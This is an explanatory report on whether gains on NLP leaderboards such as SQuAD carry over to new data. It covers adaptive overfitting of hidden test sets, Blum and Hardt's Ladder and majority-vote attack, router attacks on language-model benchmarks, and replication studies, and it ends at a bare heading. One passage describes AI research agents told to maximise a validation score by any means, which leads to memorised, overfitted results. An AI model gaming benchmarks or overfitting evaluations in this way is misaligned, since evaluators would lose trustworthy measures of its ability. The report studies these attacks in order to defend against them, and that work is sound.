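# Do gains on NLP leaderboards carry over to other datasets?

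## How leaderboards made a few datasets the measure of progress

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computer science that deals with human language, for example by translating it, classifying it or answering questions about it. Researchers judge their work largely by benchmarks, which are datasets with a fixed test set and a scoring rule. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks submissions by their score on one or more benchmarks. When a new entry scores two points above the old leader, people usually take the gain as progress on the language task itself, which is right only if the gain carries over to other data.

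*Reduced, Reused and Recycled* (Koch, Denton and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice of measuring progress on shared datasets to government funders who, after the slump in AI research of the 1980s, wanted a better idea of what their grants had achieved. The practice caught on because a single agreed score lets researchers compare methods without waiting for slower judgements such as peer review, and because small groups can compete without paying for their own data.

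Most benchmarks for systems that learn from examples have three parts. Researchers use the training set to fit the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that determine its output. They use the development set to choose between versions, for instance to decide how large to make the model or when to stop training. They keep the test set out of both steps, so that the final score measures performance on examples that weren't used to build the model. A model that had only memorised its training examples would do badly on the test set even though it did well on the training set.

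### SQuAD and its scores

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, which tests reading comprehension. The model receives a paragraph and a question, and must select the part of the paragraph that answers the question.

The Stanford group built the dataset from 536 articles, drawn at random from the 10,000 English Wikipedia articles that ranked highest on a measure of how other pages link to them. They removed short paragraphs, which left 23,215 paragraphs. They paid crowdworkers, who do small tasks online, $9 an hour to write the questions. Each worker spent about four minutes on a paragraph, typed up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. The group prompted workers to use their own words and blocked copying and pasting. For each development and test question, other workers who saw only the paragraph and the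 question marked at least two more answers.

The group split the collection by article, with 80% for training and 10% each for development and testing, so no article had questions in both the training and test sets. In this report, "SQuAD" means version 1.1 unless another version is named. That version has 87,599 training questions, 10,570 development questions and 9,533 test questions, according to Naver's *SQuAD* documentation.

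One of the paragraphs explains that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the reference answer is "gravity". Suppose a model returns "under gravity". SQuAD has two scores, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match (EM) is all or nothing: the model's answer differs from the reference, so it gets 0. F1 gives credit for overlapping words. One of the model's two words is in the reference, a precision of 1/2, and the model found the reference's only word, a recall of 1. F1 combines them:

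F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5 ≈ 0.67

If a question has several reference answers, the model gets the highest of its scores against them. The benchmark score is the average over all questions, usually written out of 100.

People lose points under these rules too. When Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one worker's answers against the others', they got 77.0 exact match (EM) and 86.8 F1 on the test set, mostly because workers disagreed about how much text to highlight ("monsoon trough" or "movement of the monsoon trough"). The leaderboard's "human performance" score is therefore well below what a careful reader's understanding of the text would merit.

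Anyone can download the training and development sets, but the test set is hidden. *CS224n Competition on The Stanford Question Answering Dataset with CodaLab* (Rajpurkar, Koo and Liang, 2017) describes how teams submit executable code for the organisers to run. More than 17 teams had done so within a year of the dataset's release. Hiding the test questions prevents teams from training on them directly, but a team can still submit repeatedly and keep whatever scores best. This can inflate its score through adaptive overfitting.

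The scores rose fast. The table lists selected entries from Stanford's official ranking, with the 2016 baseline from the original paper.

| Date | Entry | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Logistic regression baseline (version 1.0) | 40.4 | 51.0 |
| August 2016 | Match-LSTM | 60.5 | 70.7 |
| November 2016 | BiDAF | 68.0 | 77.3 |
| January 2018 | r-net+ (several models combined) | 82.7 | 88.5 |
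| October 2018 | BERT | 85.1 | 91.8 |
| May 2019 | XLNet | 89.9 | 95.1 |
| April 2020 | LUKE | 90.2 | 95.4 |
| | Human performance | 82.3 | 91.2 |

The baseline was a simple statistical classifier with hand-designed features. It scored 91.7 F1 on its own training questions but 51.0 on the development set, a gap that suggests memorising. Every system below it in the table is a neural network, and those from BERT onwards learned from billions of words of ordinary text before they were trained on SQuAD. F1 rose 44 points from the baseline to LUKE, and more than half of that gain came in the first six months. The baseline figure is for version 1.0, but Rajpurkar and colleagues found similar results on the two versions. By the end, the gains were tiny. LUKE's lead over XLNet in exact match is about 29 questions out of 9,533.

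SQuAD is no longer an active contest. As of May 2024, the newest entry in the version 1.1 ranking was a model from LG AI Research, dated July 2021, with 95.7 F1. Version 2.0 added over 50,000 questions that the paragraph does not answer. Its best entry scores 93.2 F1, against 89.5 for people, and its newest dates from September 2023. As of March 2025, nobody had changed the leaderboard's code since October 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

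### Many papers, few datasets

Research on many tasks is concentrated on a few datasets, though SQuAD was an extreme case. Koch and colleagues used Papers With Code, a catalogue that links machine learning papers to the datasets they use, to measure how unevenly the papers on each task were spread across the available datasets. They used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality, which is 0 if papers use every dataset equally often and approaches 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60, close to the income inequality of South Africa, the most unequal country in the World Bank's figures. Adjusted for the size and age of each task, the coefficient had risen by about 0.11 since 2015. Datasets introduced by just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all recorded uses.

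The rise in concentration was weaker in language research, and whether there was a rise at all depended somewhat on the statistical model Koch and colleagues chose. NLP groups also made more of their own datasets and borrowed fewer from other tasks. But concentration was high. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) reports that, across all of *Papers With Code*, the most popular 10% of NLP datasets appeared in as many papers as the other 90% together.

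Individual papers also tend to test on few datasets. In *Are We Learning Yet?*, Liao, Taori and colleagues (2021) sampled 103 benchmark papers from four large conferences between 2016 and 2021, and more than 65% tested on three datasets or fewer. Readers of such a paper have little evidence for judging whether its gains carry over to other datasets.

Leaderboards now rank large language models, which people can use without training them for each task, and some rankings are based on users' votes instead of a fixed test. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026), in *The Trust Paradox*, interviewed eight computer science researchers about these leaderboards. All eight distrusted the rankings but still used them as a rough guide; one described a ranking as a way to "limit my search space". Seven relied mainly on colleagues' recommendations when choosing a model. All three NLP researchers said that reviewers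 expect a comparison with the highest-scoring models, but none of the researchers in human–computer interaction or in systems and privacy said this. Eight interviews are too few to show how common any of this is. The "paradox" is also a little weak, since five of the eight had barely heard of these leaderboards beforehand. Still, the NLP researchers described the same pressure to use a benchmark reviewers know that led so many researchers to SQuAD.

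### The case that gains are local, and the case that they are not

Critics began to object to this arrangement around 2019. *Learning and Evaluating General Linguistic Intelligence* (2019) argued that standard evaluation encourages "models that only work well for a specific purpose" and so overstates how much of the general task researchers have solved.

Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, traced the problem to how benchmarks are built. Benchmark makers usually collect one dataset and split it at random, so any regularity in the training part also appears in the test part. These regularities can include accidents of how the crowdworkers wrote, which researchers call dataset artefacts, and a model that learns them scores higher. Linzen concluded that this setup favours models good at "capturing the statistical patterns of particular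 data sets" over those that generalise the way people do.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020), in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, made a more modest claim than Linzen, who argued that a model can climb a leaderboard by fitting the accidents of its dataset. They borrowed the economists' notion of utility, the benefit a consumer gets from a good, and treated the leaderboard as a consumer that benefits only from a model's rank. If a model also copes well with unfamiliar data, that matters a great deal to someone who has to deploy it, but a typical leaderboard "would gain no additional utility". On this account, leaderboards need not push anyone towards brittle models, but they offer no reward for avoiding them.

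Liao and colleagues point out that a benchmark is often only a challenge problem made for research, and that researchers who report a gain on it assume the new method will also help on similar real problems. This assumption, on which the whole practice rests, is plausible. A training method doesn't itself contain any Wikipedia text, so if it produces a better model from 87,599 questions about Wikipedia than the previous method did, it may well do the same with a similar number of questions about something else. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021) tested the assumption directly in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?* by checking whether different benchmarks rank the same methods similarly, a property they named concurrence. They concluded that the improvements they studied "hold broadly".

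### Methods, trained models and three different questions

Linzen and Liu's group can both be right, because "model" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean a method, which Liu and colleagues call a "modeling approach", consisting of an architecture and a training procedure that anyone can apply afresh to any dataset. It can also mean a trained model, which is the result of running that method on particular data and has fixed parameters. The "BERT" row on the SQuAD leaderboard records the score of one trained model, but researchers who call BERT an advance generally mean the method.

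With that distinction in hand, "does the gain carry over?" splits into three questions.

- **Does the score hold on new data of the same kind?** Keep the trained model as it is, write fresh questions on other Wikipedia articles in the same way, and test again. If the score falls although the new questions are no harder, the old figure owed something to the particular test questions.
- **Does the trained model work on other data?** Again leave the parameters alone, but take the questions from somewhere else, say product reviews. Now the model faces a distribution shift, a difference between the kind of data it learned from and the kind it meets.
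- **Does the method stay ahead when retrained?** Here researchers throw the old parameters away, train both the new method and its rival on the other dataset, and see which one wins there.

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD models. One uses Wikipedia articles, as SQuAD does, and the others use New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews. This let them measure performance on new data from the same source separately from performance on other sources. They did not retrain the models on the new sources, so the results don't show which method would do best if trained on reviews.

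Whether a gain carries over can depend on whether the trained models are tested on new data or the methods are retrained on it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that method A scores 90 on SQuAD and method B scores 85. Tested on product reviews without retraining, the two models score 70 and 69, so A's lead shrinks from five points to one. But if both methods are trained on reviews, they might score 88 and 83, which keeps the five-point lead. A critic could cite the first result as proof that the gain was specific to SQuAD, and a defender could cite the second as proof that it was general. Even without retraining, a drop in scores doesn't necessarily mean a smaller gain. If the models had scored 70 and 65 on reviews, each would have lost 20 points, but A would still have led by five.

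Liao and colleagues reviewed 107 survey papers on evaluation failures and grouped such problems under two terms from measurement theory. Internal validity concerns whether an improvement is real on a single benchmark. Weak baselines and overfitting from repeated use of a test set damage it, because the claimed improvement may not exist even on that benchmark. External validity concerns whether an improvement carries over to other data or to the broader task. New Wikipedia questions check the internal validity of a SQuAD score, while product reviews and retraining concern external validity.

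Liao and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of transfer for methods. *Algorithm transfer* means that a particular method's advantage on one benchmark carries over to another. For example, ResNet, an image-recognition network, beat the older VGG on both the large ImageNet benchmark and the smaller CIFAR-10. *Learning problem transfer* means that methods in general improve on one benchmark as they improve on another. As an example of this failing, they cite a study of chest X-rays in which models with higher ImageNet accuracy were not likely to do better on the X-rays, although prior training on ImageNet did help.

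### How to measure whether two benchmarks agree

To test whether methods that score higher on one benchmark generally score higher on another, researchers score a set of methods on both and compute the correlation between the scores. Two correlation measures are common.

Pearson correlation, written *r*, measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line. If *x* and *y* are a method's scores on the two benchmarks, and x̄ and ȳ the averages over all methods, then

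r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

It is 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising line, −1 when they lie exactly on a falling line, and near 0 when there is no linear trend.

Kendall's tau looks only at order. Take every pair of methods and check whether both benchmarks put the same one ahead. With *C* pairs in agreement, *D* in disagreement, *n* methods and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

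The value is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Here are four invented methods:

| Method | Benchmark X | Benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 60 |
| B | 80 | 66 |
| C | 88 | 64 |
| D | 92 | 75 |

Four methods make six pairs. On both benchmarks, D ranks above the other three methods, and B and C rank above A, so five pairs are in the same order. Only B and C switch places, with C ahead on X and B ahead on Y. So τ = (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. The Pearson correlation of the same scores is about 0.81.

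Both figures depend heavily on which methods are compared. Adding a fifth, very weak method that scores 20 on each benchmark raises tau to 0.80 and Pearson's *r* to 0.99, though the benchmarks still rank B and C in opposite orders. A study that includes old, poor methods alongside recent ones will therefore tend to report high agreement, even if its benchmarks rank the two best methods differently.

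## How repeated submissions can overfit a hidden test set

Each score a team gets back from the SQuAD leaderboard reveals a little about the hidden answers. A team that uses those scores to decide what to submit next is fitting its model to the test set without seeing it. This could in theory inflate scores by many points, but the actual inflation seems to have been much smaller, and researchers have several explanations for the difference.

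### One model, and many models chosen in advance

A model's test score is an estimate of its true score, the average it would get over an endless supply of questions written in the same way. The two differ by luck, because a model may happen to suit these particular questions. For a single model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality puts a limit on the luck. If a test set has *n* independent questions, each scored between 0 and 1, then

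P(|test score − true score| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

Exact match and F1 both lie between 0 and 1 on each question, so the inequality applies to SQuAD. Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / 2n), which is about 0.014 when n is 9,533. A single model's score is therefore within 1.4 points of its true score with at least 95% probability.

Now suppose a team fixes *k* models before it sees any scores. The probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most the sum of the *k* separate probabilities. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, take this as their starting point:

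P(at least one score is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

The margin grows from 1.4 points to 2.1 for 100 models and to only 3.0 for a million, because it depends on the logarithm of *k*. Researchers can therefore safely compare very many models on one test set, provided they chose the models beforehand.

The calculation assumes that the questions are independent, which SQuAD's are not, so its figures are optimistic. The 9,533 test questions come from only 46 articles, or about 207 questions each (Miller 2022, *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*). A model that copes badly with an article on chemistry, for example, will tend to miss many of its questions. If the correlation between two questions on the same article were just 0.01 (an invented figure), the test set would be equivalent to about 3,100 independent questions, and the margin for one model would rise from 1.4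 points to 2.4. In the extreme case, where a model gets all of an article's questions right or all of them wrong, there would in effect be 46 questions and a margin of 20 points.

Even if researchers choose their models in advance, reporting only the best score overstates how well that model performs. Suppose 100 models all have a true exact-match score of 80 and make unrelated errors. On a test set the size of SQuAD's, the best will score about 81 by chance.

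In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured this kind of inflation by deliberately using the test set to choose hyperparameters, which textbooks forbid. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose before training, such as how far to adjust the parameters at each step. For each of eight pretrained language models and three tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding benchmarks, they drew 30 random settings and trained a model with each. Then they compared the model that did best on separate validation data with the one that did best on the test set. They repeated this 30 times with new splits of the data.

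Tuning on the test set raised the average score by 1.8 points on RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), 1.3 on MRPC (whether two sentences mean the same thing) and 0.6 on CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). When all eight models were tuned this way, the rankings barely changed. One pair of adjacent models swapped places on MRPC and one pair on CoLA, and the models in each pair were too close to tell apart. But when only one model was tuned this way, it overtook at least one other in 14 of the 24 combinations of model and task. So if every team tunes on the test set, the scores are too high but the order is roughly right, whereas if only one team does, it can rank higher than it should.

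The settings in this experiment were random and did not depend on earlier scores. Fregonara and colleagues call random search "a weak adaptive querier". Their results provide little evidence about a team that studies each score before deciding what to try next.

### What changes when scores guide the next submission

Hoeffding's inequality requires a model that doesn't depend on the test questions. A team's first submission meets this condition, but a second submission doesn't if the team used the first score to design it, because that score depends on the test questions.

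One way to repair the argument is to count every model the team might submit. Exact match on 9,533 questions can take 9,534 values, and each could lead the team to a different second submission. Each of those also has 9,534 possible scores, so by the hundredth submission there are about 9,534⁹⁹ possible models. The team's strategy fixes all of them in advance, because it determines what the team would submit after any sequence of scores, so the earlier formula applies to the whole collection. But the logarithm of this number is roughly proportional to the number of submissions, and the margin for 100 submissions is about 22 points.

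That is only an upper limit. To show that the danger is real, Blum and Hardt described an attack that raises a score without any knowledge of the task. It is simplest for a test set of yes/no questions:

1. Submit *k* lists of random answers.
2. Note the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
4. Answer each question with the majority vote of the lists kept, and submit the result.

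None of the lists predicts better than chance, but one that scored 50.5% has slightly more right answers than wrong ones on this test set. A majority vote combines these small advantages. The final list's true score is still 50%, but its test score is higher by an amount on the order of √(k/n).

For 100 submissions and SQuAD's 9,533 questions, √(k/n) is about 0.10, or 10 points. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since the expression omits a constant factor. On yes/no questions, the simple version of the attack would gain roughly 2 points after 100 submissions and 22 after 10,000. Rounding the published scores is little defence, because the attack works as long as the rounding error is no larger than 1/√n, which is about 1 point for SQuAD. Scores with one decimal place are therefore precise enough for the attack to work.

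Hiding the questions doesn't stop the attack either, because the code that SQuAD teams submit can turn the text of each question into a pseudorandom choice that the team can reproduce later. SQuAD's answer format is a more serious obstacle. The answers are spans of text, so random guesses are nearly always wrong. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) proved that the worst-case inflation is smaller when each question has many possible answers. But an attacker who already has two good models can choose at random between their answers, which reduces the problem to two options on each question that exactly one of the models gets right.

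### The Ladder

The attack depends on learning the score of every submission. Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard, the Ladder, that withholds most of these scores. The organiser first chooses a step size, say 5 points. When a team submits a model, the organiser compares its test score with the team's best published score. If the new score is higher by more than the step, the organiser rounds it to the nearest multiple of the step and publishes it. Otherwise the team sees its old best score and doesn't learn whether the new model was slightly better, slightly worse or much worse.

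With steps of 5 points, the published score can rise only about 20 times, however many models the team submits. This greatly reduces the number of possible score histories, and so the number of models the team could reach by reacting to scores. Blum and Hardt proved that, with a well-chosen step, the published score stays close to the true score of the best model submitted so far. For k submissions and n test examples, the error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) with high probability, even if the team is trying to cheat. The guarantee covers only the best model, since the Ladder gives no estimate for the others.

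For a test set of SQuAD's size, the guarantee is weak at first but weakens little as submissions increase. The counting argument, with steps of 5 points, allows an error of about 15 points after 100 submissions and about 20 after a million. With exact scores, the limit is 22 points after 100 submissions, and there is no useful limit after a million. No leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of test examples.

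A fixed step of 5 points would be useless for the late SQuAD leaderboard, where leaders were a fraction of a point apart. Blum and Hardt also designed a version of the Ladder without a fixed step, which publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds one standard error of the difference between the new model and the previous best. In a simulated attack on 4,000 random labels, ordinary scoring produced badly inflated scores, while this version stayed within the error expected from chance. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine learning contest and got almost the same ranking as the original. Because that contest had little overfitting to begin with, the replay shows only that the Ladder does no harm to an honest competition. The evidence that it prevents cheating comes from the simulation.

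Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, used randomness to reduce the error from the order of n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4). Ignoring constants, this lowers the error from 4.7 points to 2.6 for a test set of SQuAD's size. However, a team with several accounts can collect separate feedback through each one. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the test set must then grow in proportion to the number of accounts to keep the same accuracy.

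### Why ordinary research does less damage

Real leaderboards seem to overfit far less than in the worst case. Miller found no evidence of adaptive overfitting when SQuAD models answered newly written questions about Wikipedia articles, and *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* found little sign of it in over a hundred Kaggle competitions.

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may behave as if the Ladder were in place, even on a leaderboard that publishes exact scores. If they use the test set only to check whether a new model scores well above the previous best, "they effectively simulate our algorithm". A team that ignores small changes in score doesn't use the information that the majority-vote attack needs. This explanation is plausible for a researcher who wants a clear new record, but less so for one who tries every small change and keeps whatever helps.

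Another explanation is that competing models make many of the same mistakes. When two models are both right or both wrong on a question, it adds nothing to the difference between their scores. If two equally good models agree in this sense on a share *a* of the questions, the standard error of their measured difference is

√((1 − a) / n)

The more often two models agree, the less their scores tend to differ by chance. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on ImageNet. On average, two classifiers agreed on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors had been unrelated. On a test set the size of SQuAD's, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two models' scores would be about 0.8 points at 85% agreement and 1.2 points at 62%.

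That margin is still larger than many of the leads on SQuAD. LUKE's tiny lead over XLNet in exact match would stand out from chance only if the two models agreed on roughly 98% of the questions. That figure does not account for repeated submissions or for questions that share an article.

Agreement between models also helps when researchers test many of them. The standard calculation adds up each model's chance of a misleading score, but similar models tend to have misleading scores at the same time, so this overstates the total risk. By that calculation, researchers could test about 257,000 models on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and still know every true score to within 1 point, with 95% probability. Mania and colleagues accounted for similarity and raised the number fourfold. Both figures apply to models chosen in advance. They also proved that similarity can help when models are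 chosen based on earlier results, and found that models from an automated search on CIFAR-10 agreed on about 97.5% of images. They left open whether models in other fields are as similar.

### Models that fit in a short description

A method can be simple to describe even if researchers saw thousands of test scores while developing it. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (Arora and Zhang, 2021) uses this to bound overfitting. A model that can be described in *b* bits is one of at most 2^b models. The formula for models chosen in advance applies to all of them at once and gives an error of order √(b/n) on *n* test examples, regardless of how many submissions the researchers made or how they reacted to the scores.

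Listing a neural network's millions of parameters would take too many bits to give a useful limit on overfitting. Arora and Zhang instead described the training recipe, since anyone with the recipe and the training data can produce an equally good model. The length of the description depends on what the reader already knows, so they imagined an expert who knew everything in the field up to the day the test set was made and then fell asleep, like Rip van Winkle. The description can leave out ideas this expert already knows, but it must spell out any later invention, because researchers may have adopted it for its good results on this test set.

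They estimated that describing ResNet-152 takes between 426 and 1,032 bits, depending on how they counted English text and whether they assumed the reader already knew AlexNet, an earlier network. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.5% on the 50,000 ImageNet images, where a prediction counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five. The bound puts its true error rate below 7.4% with the shortest description and below 9.5% with the longest.

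The same argument gives a looser bound for SQuAD, which has about a fifth as many test examples. With a 426-bit description, a model that scored 90 in exact match could have a true score as low as 80. A description of BERT would probably also be longer, because a reader who fell asleep in June 2016 wouldn't know about the transformer, the type of network BERT uses.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested the idea on AI research agents, which suit this test better than human researchers because a fresh copy has no memory of earlier experiments. One agent, the explorer, built up to several hundred models for a task and received a validation score for each. A second agent condensed the explorer's best recipe into a prompt of 32 tokens (words or pieces of words). A third, the reproducer, received only this prompt and the training data. All three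 were instances of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

The group ran this on eight datasets, including film-review sentiment and language modelling. They had a reproducer rebuild the explorer's model at 41 points where the explorer had set a new record. In 38 cases the reproducer's model came within 5% of the explorer's validation result or beat it. With an empty prompt, reproducers matched only the explorer's first attempt, so the short prompts carried useful information.

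Bertran and colleagues also tried a strict form of the Ladder, which told the explorer only whether each model had beaten the previous best. On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well with this single bit as with exact scores. This supports Blum and Hardt's suggestion, because it means a researcher can make progress without the fine detail in the scores.

To see what real overfitting would look like, the group then gave explorers the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on untouched data. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at every one of those 38 checkpoints but at only 6 of the other 64, because a prompt that short could convey a good recipe but not the memorised answers.

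The reproducers may have had prior knowledge of the datasets, though, because Claude learned from text written long after several of them appeared. It may already have known which methods work well on them, or even some of the validation examples. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge the risk of memorised examples and suggest repeating the test on datasets newer than the model.

### Leaderboards with many criteria

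The Ladder works because models ranked by a single score can set only a limited number of clear records. Many leaderboards for language models now report results on several tasks, and users can choose how to weight them. Suppose three models in turn score 90 and 10, 60 and 60, and 10 and 90 on two tasks. On the plain average, the second model sets a record and the third doesn't. But someone who cares only about the second task would rank the third model first. Each model is the best so far under some weighting, so each time the developer learns something new about the test set.

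Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, worked out how large a test set must be in the worst case for a leaderboard to report the best score accurately, under any weighting of the criteria, after *k* submissions that react to earlier results. For a fixed number of criteria, the necessary size grows with log *k*, as it does for the ordinary Ladder, but it rises exponentially with the number of criteria. Once that number is of order log *k*, the test set must grow with √*k*, the same rate as if the leaderboard had to report an accurate score for every submission. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 doubles log *k* but multiplies √*k* by ten.

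They also designed a Frontier Ladder, which keeps a new result only if it is clearly better than the earlier ones under some weighting, and adds random noise to what it publishes. The test set it needs is close to the theoretical minimum size, but that size still grows exponentially. Publishing only the winner's name doesn't help much either. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't tell from it whether five or ten criteria are already too many.

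Allouah and Duchi attacked four language-model benchmarks, using stored results. For each benchmark, they picked two real models and built "routers" that randomly choose which model answers each prompt. They submitted 2,048 routers to LiveBench and 32,768 to each of the other benchmarks, then combined the promising ones by majority vote, much as Blum and Hardt had combined random answers.

They compared two kinds of feedback. With a single score, the attacker sees a result only when it sets a new record for the average. With Pareto feedback, the attacker sees a router's score on every task, unless an earlier submission was at least as good on all tasks and better on one. The table gives the 90th percentile, over 250 trials, of the gap between the published best score and the best score on held-out questions. It also gives the share of "false winners", trials in which the final router came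 first on the leaderboard but not on the held-out questions.

| Benchmark | Gap in points, Pareto | Gap in points, single score | False winners, Pareto | False winners, single score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM Capabilities | 6.36 | 3.86 | 93.2% | 56.0% |
| LiveBench | 10.54 | 7.22 | 88.4% | 76.0% |
| HELM Lite | 4.62 | 2.00 | 99.2% | 0.8% |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 11.93 | 3.48 | 100% | 61.2% |
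| Average | 8.36 | 4.14 | 95.2% | 48.5% |

Pareto feedback was worse on every benchmark, but the results for a single score were also concerning. One reason is that this leaderboard published every new record, however small, whereas the Ladder requires a clear improvement. When Allouah and Duchi required a margin of half a point on HELM Capabilities, false winners fell from 56.0% to 8.4% with a single score, but only from 93.2% to 66.8% with Pareto feedback.

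These deliberate attacks, which used thousands of submissions, show that the benchmarks are vulnerable, but not that published rankings are wrong. Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. SQuAD's good record is weak evidence about leaderboards with ten tasks, because its two closely related scores gave competitors little of this kind of feedback. To learn how much ordinary development overfits those larger leaderboards, researchers would have to trace which comparisons guided the design of later models and then test those models on fresh questions. That is difficult when developers can try many variants in private and publish only one.

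## Whether gains hold on new test data from the same source

The most direct way to check whether researchers have overfitted a test set is to collect a second one from the same source by the same method and run the old models on it.

### Rebuilding SQuAD's test set

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, built a new test set for SQuAD, using the original code where they could. They drew 48 articles at random from the same list of 10,000 Wikipedia articles that SQuAD drew from, leaving out any in the training or development set. They used each article's text from around June 2016, when SQuAD came out, and matched the lengths of the original paragraphs.

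They then hired crowdworkers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to write and answer questions. They kept the instructions, screen layout and four minutes per paragraph from 2016, and raised pay only for inflation, to $9.60 an hour. The two differences were that the Stanford group's platform for managing workers no longer existed, and that each worker now handled at most five paragraphs instead of a whole article. This produced 7,938 new questions.

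Because SQuAD required teams to submit their code, Miller and colleagues could rerun more than 100 old submissions with the same parameters and settings as when they entered the leaderboard. The models' F1 scores on the original test set ranged from 54.7 to 95.1.

### Three reasons for a drop

If a model scores lower on the new questions, the drop is the sum of three gaps:

old score − new score = (old score − true score on the old kind of question) + (true score on the old kind − true score on the new kind) + (true score on the new kind − new score)

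The first bracket is the *adaptivity gap*, the part of the old score that came from fitting the old test set. The second is the *distribution gap*, which would be positive if, for example, the new workers wrote harder or sloppier questions. The third is the *generalization gap*, which comes from chance variation in the new sample. Miller and colleagues put the margin of error from this variation at about 0.6 F1 for a typical model. Their estimate is probably too small, because they treat the questions as independent when they come from only 48 articles.

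If a model's score falls from 90 to 87 on new test data, the cause could be overfitting, harder questions, or both. To tell these apart, Miller and colleagues looked at the pattern across all the models. Harder questions should lower the scores of old and new models alike, while overfitting should mostly affect later models, whose designers had seen more test scores. On a plot of new scores against old ones, overfitting would show as a curve that flattens towards the right, where leaderboard scores keep rising but scores on new questions stall.

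When each model's new score is plotted against its old one, the points fall close to a straight line with a slope of 0.92. The line accounts for 99% of the variation in the new scores. Old and new scores differed by 1.5 F1 on average, and by no more than 2.7 for 95% of the models.

| Model | F1, original test set | F1, new Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Match-LSTM | 73.7 | 73.4 |
| BiDAF (AllenNLP version) | 77.2 | 76.5 |
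| BiDAF with self-attention and ELMo | 85.9 | 83.8 |
| BERT-Large baseline | 92.7 | 90.8 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 92.3 |
| Miller and colleagues themselves | 95.1 (development set) | 92.4 |

The drops get larger towards the top of the leaderboard. A slope of 0.92 means that ten extra points on the old test set corresponded to about nine on the new one, and mild overfitting could also produce that. But the straightness of the line and the human scores are evidence against overfitting. The researchers practised on 500 training questions and then answered about 1,000 from each set. Their average fell by 2.7 points, as XLNet's did, even though their answers had not been tuned to the old test set. Each person's score has a margin of error of more than a point, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that the new questions are slightly harder for people and models already near the maximum score.

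Some of the new questions were also flawed. Miller and colleagues inspected 1,894 questions on which the crowdworkers had disagreed, removed 85 and deleted faulty answers from another 444. The models scored 0.86 F1 points higher on average on the cleaned set. Nobody cleaned the original test set in this way, so one can't simply subtract the 0.86 points from the drop.

Exact match fell further than F1, by 4.6 points on average, though the slope was again 0.92. The models were probably still finding the right part of the paragraph but selecting a little more or less of it than the new workers did.

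### The development set as a second check

The public development set provides another check. The Stanford group collected it together with the hidden test set, so there is little or no distribution gap between the two. Teams can score their models on the development set as often as they like. If using those scores to choose between versions of a model inflated them much, the best models would do noticeably better on the development set than on the test set.

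The slope between the two sets of scores was 0.97, and the only three models far from the line had trained directly on the development questions. Gross overfitting would therefore show up in the plot. Training on those questions gave little or no benefit on others. One of the three, XLNet-123++, scored 94.9 F1 on the hidden test set, the same as the plain XLNet-123, and beat it by only 0.1 on the new Wikipedia questions.

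Individual models can depart from a trend that fits a hundred models well. One team entered several versions of a model called MARS. The September version scored 0.3 F1 higher than the June version on the leaderboard, but 1.4 lower on the 7,938 new but similar questions, and it fell 12 places in the ranking. It may have overfitted the test set, or something in the new articles may have been harder for it.

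A later replication covered named-entity recognition, the task of finding names of people, places and organisations in text. *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?* (2022) compared models' results on a test set that researchers had used for about twenty years and on a new one, CoNLL++. The slope was 2.73, so each point gained on the old test set corresponded to almost three on the new one. The paper concludes that two decades of work had caused no adaptive overfitting. The slope does not fully establish this, because something else must have made it so steep, perhaps that older models do worse on more recent text, and this could hide a small amount of overfitting. But the result does show that newer models' gains were not limited to the old test set.

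### Kaggle's private scores

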